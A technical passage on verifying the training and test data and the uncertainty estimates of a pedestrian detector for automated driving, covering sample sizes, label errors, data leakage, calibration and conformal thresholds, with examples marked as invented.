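| Completeness | A labeller overlooks a person behind a van | Experts search a random sample of whole images | At most 1% of pedestrians without a box |
| Coverage of the ODD | No half-hidden children in night rain | Count pedestrians in each combination of conditions | No combination below its minimum |
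| Independence | One drive supplies both training and test images | Search for near-duplicates and shared drives | None |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which camera recorded a batch | Follow sampled images back to their source | Every sampled image has a full record |
| Sensor integrity | A sensor's clock runs 50 ms late | Compare the sensors' timing on a known object | Within 10 ms |

Research on these parts of data quality is uneven. Of the 27 studies in the review, 14 dealt with noisy or wrong values and only three with the quality of labels. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) used emergency braking for pedestrians as an example and found no proper way to determine how much data such a function needs, or how good the data must be. ISO/PAS 8800 has since supplied a process, but developers still have to work out the required amount and quality.

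### From a hazard to a dataset requirement

Engineers start with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and look for defects in the data that could cause it. One method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. Applied to "images of pedestrians at night", the guidewords suggest a dataset with no such images, one with too few, and one with reflections labelled as pedestrians. Fault tree analysis instead works back from the hazard to its possible causes. Engineers then write a requirement for each plausible defect.

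Hawkins (2025) traces the whole chain of requirements for a traffic-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI. The chain begins with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. That limit leads to a requirement that the detector find stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, and then to a minimum mean average precision of 90. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 100, averaged over the classes of object, that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects, places its boxes more exactly and raises fewer false alarms.

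The images in the dataset must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, and every sign must be one found on UK roads. Each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The dataset must contain the same number of samples of each sign, and it must include samples of every viable combination of six features such as rain, fog and glare.

The available data, about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, all recorded in Germany, meets these requirements only partly. The developers in the example delete signs that UK roads do not have, merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. The dataset still lacks British signs that have no German counterpart, and merging classes meets the rule on equal numbers only by changing what counts as a class. Hawkins presents a single pass through a process that would normally repeat, so a real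 project could return to both problems.

A requirement also needs the right unit. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give the example of a test set with at least 2,200 frames. A script can easily check that, but a camera running at 30 frames per second records that many in 73 seconds, perhaps on one street. Another of their examples allows up to 70% of a labelled pedestrian to be hidden. Without a minimum as well, a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass.

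### How many pedestrians the test data needs

For the invented detector, the right unit is an encounter with a pedestrian. The developer wants to show that the miss rate is below 1% in each of the four conditions. Suppose it is exactly 1% in one of them. The detector then finds any given pedestrian with probability 0.99, and finds *n* independent pedestrians in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the chance of such a lucky run must be at most 5%:

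0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer must test the detector on at least 299 independent pedestrians, with no misses. Making the same claim for each of four conditions requires 1,196 pedestrians.

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by detecting all 299 pedestrians. Allowing one miss raises the number of pedestrians needed to 473. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing, because adding pedestrians after each miss until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

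A camera can record 299 frames of one person waiting at a crossing in ten seconds, but these frames do not supply the 299 independent results needed. The person wears the same coat under the same street lamp in every frame, so a detector that finds the person in one frame will almost certainly do so in the next. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 299 times is correct only if each result is independent of the others. In the extreme case where the frames all succeed or fail together, a detector with a 1% miss rate passes all 299 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.05, so the test does almost nothing to rule out such a detector.

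The earlier formula for clustered observations leads to much the same conclusion in less extreme cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between frames, 299 frames of one pedestrian count as 299 / (1 + 298 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent observations, and a single success rules out only miss rates above 95%. If the 299 frames show ten pedestrians for about 30 frames each, they count as about 11 observations, and 11 successes rule out miss rates above 24%.

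The requirement itself can still use frames. Hawkins sets a percentage of frames because the vehicle must detect the same sign several times before it acts. The developer can use frames to define success for each pedestrian, as SMIRK's developers did, and then count pedestrians.

### Counting combinations of conditions

During collection, the developer records the number of encounters for each combination of conditions in a coverage table. The table below is an invented example showing the detector's training data after the first season of recording.

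| Pedestrian | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in full view | 41,000 | 6,200 | 9,800 | 1,400 |
| Adult half hidden | 8,900 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 210 |
| Child in full view | 5,200 | 640 | 480 | 35 |
| Child half hidden | 1,100 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

The dataset contains no half-hidden children in night rain. This gap is visible only in the combined table. Separate totals would look reassuring because they show 7,635 children, 13,390 half-hidden pedestrians and 1,645 encounters in night rain. The dataset also has fewer than the required 2,000 encounters with children in every condition except dry days.

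The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins uses three features with four levels each (rain, fog and angle of glare) and three with three levels each (ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign). That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, which is less than one for each of the 43 signs. Some combinations cannot occur, but even if there were half as many, each would have very little data.

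Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness, which here means a manageable 183 pairs. However, the case missing from the table, a half-hidden child in night rain, combines four properties. A check of pairs would overlook it because the data contains children in night rain, half-hidden pedestrians in night rain and half-hidden children by day. Developers therefore have to add the combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. For the test data, Hawkins has domain experts name conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Where real images are scarce, the developers in the example add artificial ones, which help only as far as they resemble the real conditions.

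### Sensors that disagree about the time

Even a well-filled table is misleading if the measurements behind it are wrong. Many developers use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to establish where objects really were. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 ms for one sweep, during which a car on a motorway travels about 3 m. If a labeller fits a box to the laser points but the dataset gives every box in the sweep the same timestamp, the box marks where the car was before or after that time.

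*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examines ten sequences from each of three datasets for this error. The researchers recalculated the box positions so that each object followed a physically possible path and matched its laser points. Some original boxes were up to 2.5 m out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and faster objects had larger errors.

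They then added random errors of similar size to the validation labels of Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, and scored an unchanged detector against the altered labels. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a loss of 4.5 points, which is almost twice its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. The experiment probably overstates the effect for the whole dataset, because they chose the sequences with the fastest objects.

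A 50 ms clock error affects the invented detector mainly because the car is moving. At 60 km/h the car covers 0.8 m in that time, while a pedestrian walks only about 7 cm. If a lidar with a late clock supplies the distances for the test data, some pedestrians are recorded on the wrong side of the 40 m limit, and the test wrongly includes or excludes them. Engineers can check the clock by driving past a fixed post at several speeds. If the calculated position of the post shifts in proportion to the speed, the clocks disagree.

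### Measuring the quality of labels

Labelling begins with a written guide that settles doubtful cases, such as reflections or a person pushing a bicycle. To test whether the guide is clear, two people label the same images without seeing each other's work. Suppose they judge 1,000 figures that might be pedestrians. Both say yes to 880 and no to 40, and they disagree on 80, with each of them saying yes to half of those. They agree on 92%, but they would often agree by chance, because each says yes 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

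κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.853, so κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. There is therefore considerable confusion about the doubtful figures despite the 92% agreement, and the developer should improve the guide before labelling a million images.

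The two labellers have to work separately because people tend to accept a suggestion. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who did not. For kitchen objects in the COCO image collection, annotators who saw the proposal chose that class more often, by 17 percentage points. In KITTI, a widely used set of German street scenes, the researchers found little or no such effect.

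Two labellers can agree closely and still miss the same pedestrian. The number they both missed can be estimated with the arithmetic ecologists use to estimate animal populations by catching animals twice. If one labeller finds 900 pedestrians, the other finds 850 and they have 800 in common, the estimated total is 900 × 850 / 800 ≈ 956. Together they found 950, so about six are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the labellers miss pedestrians independently, and a pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both to see.

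A later audit estimates how many errors remain. If experts check 500 random boxes and find ten wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Checking boxes cannot reveal pedestrians who have none, so the experts must also search a sample of whole images.

Missing boxes are a serious problem in practice. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Several people searched each image, and each candidate received at least 22 answers about whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 pedestrians with no box and 156 with badly fitting boxes. Under stricter rules, which excluded small figures, doubtful cases and regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", 206 errors remained, so at least 18% of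 the pedestrians had a missing or badly fitting box.

A label error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) relabelled all seven main KITTI classes, with at least 11 people judging each object. Counting every visible object, they found 22,710 missing boxes, equal to 57% of the original number of labels. When they counted only clear objects at least 40 pixels high, the number fell to 961, or 2.4%. A developer who states a label error rate should therefore also state the minimum object size, the treatment of ignored regions and the level of agreement required between annotators.

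### What label errors do to a test result

The same researchers scored six detectors against the original and the corrected labels. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Its score probably rose because many of its apparent false alarms were real objects that had no box in the original labels. The detectors trained on KITTI seem to have learned to ignore what the original labellers ignored. KITTI is an extreme case, because the new labels include objects in the "don't care" regions. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, relabelling increased the number of objects by only 5%, and all six scores rose by 2 to 10 points.

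Average precision does not convert directly into a miss rate, but an invented example shows how incomplete labels could affect the 1% limit. Of 1,000 real pedestrians in the test data, labellers have boxed 900. The detector misses nine of those, so its measured miss rate is 1.0%. The other 100 were hard for people to see, and the detector misses 30 of them. Its true miss rate is therefore 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, and a larger sample labelled in the same way would not reveal this.

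Software can suggest where labels are wrong, usually by listing confident detections that match no labelled box. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that such methods cost less than labelling from scratch but missed up to 44% of the errors, and up to 66% when small figures were counted. In 2026 the best method on KITTI ranked unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. It found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) adds that automatic checks find wrong classes reliably but have difficulty with misplaced boxes and rare errors.

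A developer can test such a checker by planting known errors in a dataset. *AutoVDC* (2025) does this with shifted, swapped, missing and extra boxes in two driving datasets. Results from planted errors are probably optimistic, since the 2026 study found that existing methods do much worse on real errors than earlier results on artificial ones had suggested.

### Keeping training and test data apart

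If the test images are too similar to the training images, the detector can score well by remembering the training images. This is called data leakage, and the usual cause is splitting the data at random. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car maker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. With such a split, a pedestrian who appears in 30 frames will almost certainly end up in both sets, because the chance of all 30 frames landing in the same set is about 1 in 44,000.

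In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of data leakage using Volvo Cars' Cirrus dataset. They trained a detector on images from five drives and tested it on 1,790 images from two others. They then replaced some of the training images with copies of test images and retrained the detector, repeating each step ten times with different random choices. With no leakage, the mean average precision was 48.6. Copying a tenth of the test images into the training set raised it to 59.5, and copying all of them raised it to 83.5.

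If, in the first step, the detector had become perfect on the copied tenth and stayed the same on the rest, the score would have risen to about 0.9 × 48.6 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 54. This estimate is rough because average precision is not a simple average over images. But the actual rise was larger, which suggests that the detector also improved on unseen frames from the same drives.

To search for near-duplicates, a program reduces each image to a perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes when the image is rescaled or slightly recoloured. The program then counts the positions in which two codes differ. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of computer hardware, puts images into one group if their 64-bit codes differ from that of a central image in at most six bits. It also defines a simple measure of leakage:

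leakage rate = test images that share a group with a training image / all test images

A random split of those photographs had a leakage rate of 0.75, and keeping each group on one side of the split reduced it to zero. Hashing can still fail to match images of the same street taken from opposite directions. The engineers Babu and colleagues interviewed therefore also use a neural network to compare the content of images, and GPS positions to group recordings from the same area.

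The simplest precaution is to assign whole drives, and preferably whole districts, to either the training set or the test set. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, and found that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 m of a training scene. A new split by region cut this to 0.20% but changed the mix of cities, and Las Vegas now supplies more than half of the test scenes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) split two other datasets by location and kept weather and time of day balanced for one of them. Because separating locations can change the mix of test scenes, the developer should fill in the coverage table again afterwards.

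How much shared locations matter depends on the task. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which draws road maps from aerial and vehicle images, found a modest difference between familiar and unfamiliar areas for maps of 60 × 30 m, and a much larger one for maps of 100 × 50 m. Shared streets probably inflate a pedestrian detector's score less, because pedestrians move, but the detector could still memorize fixed objects, such as a particular lamp post that it has learned is not a person.

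### Correcting, freezing and versioning

When the checks reveal defects, the developer corrects the data and repeats the checks. Cheap corrections can add errors. In the 2025 recheck of KITTI, the cheapest strategy only asked 11 people whether the object was a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors. Correcting only the labels that disagree with the detector's output raises the detector's score without improving the model, because it removes the label errors that count against the detector and leaves those that match its mistakes. The developer should therefore review a random sample of the other labels in the same way.

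The developer then freezes the dataset, which consists of the images, the labels, the labelling guide, the assignment to training or test data, and the results of the checks. The developer also records a checksum for each file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. To check traceability, an auditor picks images at random and follows each one back to the vehicle, camera, software version and labeller. The records must also let the developer find every image that particular cameras recorded, for example if a batch of cameras turns out to have had a faulty lens coating.

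Any later change produces a new version, and the affected checks start again. The test data should change least. One engineer told Babu and colleagues that constantly re-splitting the data had caused leakage, because no valid test set remained. All six interviewees who worked on data and models had encountered leakage, but the system designers and verification engineers had not encountered it in their daily work. The people who sign off a test may therefore not recognise leakage. In Hawkins's process, people outside the development team create the final test data, which helps only if they know which drives the developers used for training.

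### A perfectly labelled dataset without wheelchair users

Suppose the detector's dataset passes all these checks but contains no wheelchair users. Every box is correct, two labellers agree completely, no drive appears in both the training and test sets, and the clocks match. The coverage table has no row for wheelchair users, so their absence leaves no empty cell. The detector finds 299 out of 299 pedestrians in each of the four conditions. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to people like those in the test data.

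A random sample from real traffic might not reveal the gap. If one encounter in 500 involves a wheelchair user and the detector misses 40% of them, those misses add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall miss rate. A random sample of 299 pedestrians would also have a 55% chance of containing no wheelchair user.

The rows of the coverage table must therefore come from the safety requirement, not from the categories in the data. If the requirement explicitly includes people in wheelchairs and the dataset has none, their row will contain only zeros and the dataset will fail verification. If the requirement uses only the word "pedestrian", the same dataset may pass, and no one will notice the omission unless they compare the requirement with the people who use the road.

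A labelling guide can make the omission of wheelchair users look correct. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians and for sitting people. When Penquitt and colleagues rechecked its pedestrian labels, they counted a human as a pedestrian only if the person was standing, walking or running. Under that rule, leaving out a wheelchair user would not count as an error.

Suitable data is hard to find. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, reports that widely used driving datasets do not distinguish pedestrians with such aids from other pedestrians. An older collection with wheelchair classes has more than 17,000 images, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that they come from hospitals and other indoor settings. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*,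 assembled 467 images to test whether models can tell types of wheelchair apart. The images form 192 capture groups, so they provide at most about 192 independent observations. Wheelchairs also differ widely in frame, propulsion and appearance, so a few hundred pictures of one hospital's chairs would be weak evidence of how a model handles others.

The developer could record volunteers on a closed road. Applying the 1% limit to wheelchair users separately would take 299 independent encounters in each condition, and ten volunteers passing the camera thirty times each would not provide them, because repeat passes by the same person are not independent. If the developer cannot collect enough encounters, it has to state the gap in the safety case, and the car needs some other protection, such as a radar that reacts to any obstacle. Excluding wheelchair users from the ODD, as the developer did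 with fog, would not work, because the car would have to detect a wheelchair user to determine that it had left its ODD.

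## Uncertainty analysis: testing whether the model knows when it may be wrong

Uncertainty analysis tests whether the model's outputs can warn the car that a detection is doubtful, and sets rules for using those outputs. Even if a developer checks the data carefully, the detector will encounter pedestrians who look unlike those in the dataset, and others who are barely visible to the camera. The car could respond to a warning by pre-charging its brakes, slowing down or telling the driver that emergency braking is unavailable.

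Developers get little detailed guidance on uncertainty analysis. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, a page advertising the institute's services, notes that many standards call for concrete approaches but describe them only in broad terms. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists how perception uncertainty affects the analysis under ISO 21448 as a subject for future empirical research.

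### Noise, ignorance and thin evidence

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input. If raindrops blur a distant figure into the background, the image no longer contains the information needed to recognise a person. Training on more such images will not help, but a better sensor or a cleaner lens might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A detector trained on no images of wheelchair users may fail to detect one even in a sharp, well-lit image, and adding such images to the training data would help.

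The third kind is the engineers' doubt about the safety evidence. Burton and Herd, as summarised by Nolte and colleagues, call it assurance uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether a claim has been or will be satisfied. The detector may be excellent in night rain, but testing it there on 20 pedestrians is not enough to justify that claim.

The first two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a small camera experiment that counted a success only when the detector found the pedestrian in three consecutive frames. The detection rate was 100% in dry weather and 8.3% in rain. An air-pressure device at the camera raised the rate in rain to 41.6%, which suggests that noise caused some of the misses, because the device acts on the image and not on the network. The remaining misses could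 have either cause, since rainy images may also have been rare in the detector's training data.

Assurance uncertainty is easier to quantify, because it depends on the number of tests. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divided the validation images of BDD100K, a public driving dataset, by weather and time of day. Their detector found 65.3% of all people, 58.1% of those on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They calculate uncertainty as 2 / (*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of people in the test. This gives 0.08 for the 22 foggy cases and less than 0.0001 for all 24,650 people together, so the pooled figure looks very precise but hides the conditions in which the detector does poorly. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a reason to collect more data. But a detector that really finds 65% of people would be extremely unlikely to find only 5 of 22,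 unless the 22 people come from only a few images.

### What a confidence score measures

The score that the detector gives each box looks like a probability. To produce it, the last layer of the network calculates a number *z*, called the logit, and converts it:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. Training raises the scores of labelled pedestrians and lowers those of everything else. Once the network gets nearly all the training images right, more extreme logits still reduce the training error a little, so the scores on new images often end up too high. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports such overconfidence in a detector that uses lidar. Scores can also be too low. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a basic detector, tested on German street scenes, was right more often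 than its scores implied. A developer therefore has to measure each detector instead of correcting for overconfidence by rule of thumb.

Even an accurate score would not separate the kinds of uncertainty. A detector could give the same score of 0.4 to an adult blurred by rain and to a clearly visible wheelchair user. The score also covers only the object's class. Yang and colleagues point out that a high score does not guarantee a well-placed box, so the detector can be right that there is a pedestrian but wrong about whether the person is on the road or the pavement. A score for one box also does not indicate how many pedestrians the developer has tested in similar conditions.

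### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 contain a pedestrian, and likewise for every other score. To check this, the developer runs it on labelled images from outside the training data and sorts the boxes into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between score and hit rate, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

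ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − s_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of boxes in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of boxes, *p_b* is the share of boxes in the bin that match a real pedestrian, and *s_b* is the mean score of all boxes in the bin. The table gives an invented example.

| Score | Boxes | Mean score | Share that are real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
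| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.045, so the scores are off by 4.5 percentage points on average.

Errors in different conditions can cancel out. Suppose that 4% of the boxes scored at 0.9 come from night rain, where only 66% of them are real, and that 91% of the boxes from other conditions are real. The overall share is 0.96 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.66 = 0.90, so the measured error is zero, although the scores in night rain are 24 points too high. The developer therefore has to calculate the ECE separately for each condition.

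Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful scores. If 80% of all boxes are real and the detector scores every box at 0.8, the ECE is zero, but the scores cannot help the car tell a person from a shadow. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores make this distinction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real pedestrian has a higher score than a randomly chosen false box, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

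Missed pedestrians are a more serious problem for the ECE, because a missed object has no score and so does not appear in the calculation (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Suppose an image shows ten pedestrians and the developer keeps only the one box with a score of 0.99. If that box is correct, the calibration error is 0.01, even though the detector has now missed nine people. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) warn that the usual calibration measures favour discarding nearly all boxes in this way. Keeping every box doesn't solve the problem, because many detectors output hundreds of boxes with scores near zero, and these dominate the average.

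Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error, which groups the boxes by labelled object, so a missed object counts against the detector. A safety team could also report the ECE and the miss rate at the same threshold, which keeps both numbers easy to interpret.

Other variants account for the box itself. Beemelmanns and colleagues use one that replaces the yes-or-no match with a quality value, which falls from 1 for a perfectly placed box to 0 for one that is 2 m off. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also sorts boxes by position and size, which could reveal scores that are right for nearby adults but too high for small, distant figures. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, found that the estimated error depends on whether it is averaged over boxes or images. An acceptance criterion such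 as "ECE below 0.05" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the bins, the minimum score, the matching rule and the averaging.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest way to correct the scores is to divide every logit by a fixed number *T*, the temperature, before converting it:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With a temperature of *T* = 2, a logit of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The developer picks the temperature that makes the scores best fit labelled images the network was not trained on. In the car, dividing by the temperature adds one division per box and needs no extra memory.

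Temperature scaling with a single temperature keeps the boxes in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a car that brakes for every box above 0.5 will brake for the same boxes as before. The scaling makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't detect any more pedestrians at that threshold.

Beemelmanns and colleagues compared several calibration corrections on nuScenes, a dataset with six cameras and a lidar. They fitted each one on 40% of the validation data and tested it on the rest. For their camera-based detector, using a separate temperature for each object class reduced the calibration error from 8.6% to 5.3%. Isotonic regression, which corrects the scores with a step function that never decreases, reduced it to 3.0%.

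They then applied the same corrections to artificially degraded sensor data, where the uncorrected error was 13.0%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 10.3%, and isotonic regression to 7.4%. Even isotonic regression left more than twice as much error as it had on ordinary data.

Their own method also compares the network's internal features for a box with those of correctly detected training objects. Adding this comparison to isotonic regression improved the result on degraded data only slightly, to 7.2%. The gain was larger when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The comparison took 9 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.6 ms in a simpler version that worked almost as well.

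### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from differences between the outputs of several networks. The developer trains the networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and runs all of them on every image. Software then groups strongly overlapping boxes of the same class and merges each group into one box. An object's position is uncertain if the networks place their boxes far apart, and its existence is uncertain if only some of them detect it.

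Yang and colleagues express the second kind of disagreement by multiplying the highest score in the group by the share of networks that found the object. If three of five networks detect a pedestrian and the highest score is 0.9, the merged score is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, 10% of them in this experiment. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the same image produces slightly different boxes on each pass through the network. The spread of these boxes indicates the uncertainty. The car stores only one network but has to run at least part of it several times. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the method as a coarse approximation.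 It often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and separates it poorly from noise, and its results depend on the chosen dropout rate.

Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, tested both methods on Cityscapes and on a version of it with artificial fog that limits visibility to 150 m. They also tested dropout combined with their own method, which lets one network produce five sets of boxes at once.

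| Method | Time for the decoder | Stored weights | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.7 ms | 43 million | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes in parallel | 18.4 ms | 43 million | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 53.4 ms | 89 million | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| Dropout with five sets of boxes | 18.4 ms | 43 million | 10.4% | 14.0% |

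The ensemble was best calibrated, but its error in fog was still slightly larger than that of the single network in clear weather. The times cover only the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into boxes, and were measured on a workstation graphics card, so a car's computer may well be slower. Running five decoders one after the other takes longer than the 33 ms between images from a camera that records 30 frames per second. At 60 km/h, the car also travels another 0.7 m during the extra 43 ms before it can react. The five members share the part of the network that processes the image first. Five fully separate networks would need about five times the memory and computation of one.

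An ensemble doesn't always help. When Beemelmanns and colleagues ran six networks on nuScenes, the calibration error of the camera-based detector rose from 8.6% to 9.1%, and its average precision fell from 38 to 33. They blame the merging step, which wrongly combined neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. The same mistake could easily happen with pedestrians at a crossing, so a developer has to test the merging rule as well as the networks.

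### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into a threshold with a statistical guarantee, and it works even if the scores are poorly calibrated. The developer collects labelled calibration cases from outside the training data and gives each a number for how badly the model did. For the pedestrian detector, this can be 1 minus the highest score of any box on the pedestrian. A pedestrian with a box scored 0.9 gets 0.1, and one with no box gets 1.

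*Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (2026) states the general rule. With *n* calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest number, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 999 pedestrians and a 1% target, *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest number. If that number is 0.93, the car must accept every box with a score of at least 0.07.

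If a new pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the 999, and all 1,000 are ranked from easiest to hardest to detect, the new pedestrian is equally likely to have any rank. The probability of a rank among the first 990 is therefore 99%, and the detector finds everyone in those ranks at the chosen threshold. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. As in the miss-rate test, each of the 999 cases must be a different person.

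If ten or more of the 999 pedestrians have no box, the 990th number is 1 and no threshold can reach the target, so the developer needs a better detector.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes about 1,000 cases as sufficient for most purposes, but explains that the coverage for any one set will differ somewhat from the target. With 999 cases and a 1% target, the true miss rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% in nine out of ten sets, and it exceeds 1% in 46% of sets. This is a problem for a car maker, whose cars will use one particular threshold calculated from one set. To be 95% confident that this threshold misses at most 1%, the developer would have to set it at the 995th smallest number instead of the 990th.

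In the vehicle, conformal prediction needs only one comparison per box. Its main drawbacks are that it requires labelled examples of pedestrians and that a low threshold lets through false alarms.

### When 99% on average means 80% in night rain

Like the overall miss rate, a correct guarantee can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the threshold covers 99.8% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 80% in night rain, which makes up 4% of driving. The average is

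0.96 × 99.8% + 0.04 × 80% ≈ 99.0%

The 99% guarantee holds overall, but the car misses one in five pedestrians in night rain, 20 times the limit. The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each condition, calibrated on cases from that condition. For a 1% target, the formula needs at least 99 cases per condition, and more are advisable because the result varies widely between small sets.

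Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested this remedy in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They used the first step of a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) and aimed to miss at most 20% of objects. On bad-weather images, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all weather. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

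Darkness was much harder. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% target, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any car could brake for. The detector had learned from everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, so a specialised one would probably do better. But the 20% target is also far looser than the 1% that the invented detector has to meet.

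Separate thresholds also require the car to identify which condition it is in. Distance and time of day are easy to measure, but the software Taylor and colleagues tried for recognising weather from camera images could not isolate fog. If the car misclassifies night rain as a dry night, it applies the wrong threshold.

### Setting thresholds for the car's response

The developer first sets acceptance criteria for each condition. For the invented detector, the developer allows at most four misses among 1,000 independent pedestrians, which supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The ECE, measured on boxes with a score above 0.1, must not exceed 0.05. The table shows the invented results at two possible thresholds.

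| Condition | Missed at 0.5 | Missed at 0.1 | ECE | False boxes above 0.1 in the car's path, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Rainy day | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Dry night | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Rainy night | 31 | 4 | 0.12 | 9 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the results for night rain fail both criteria. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the misses to four, but the car would then brake unnecessarily nine times an hour. The developer can use both thresholds, so that the car brakes fully above 0.5 and pre-charges its brakes and slows gently between 0.1 and 0.5.

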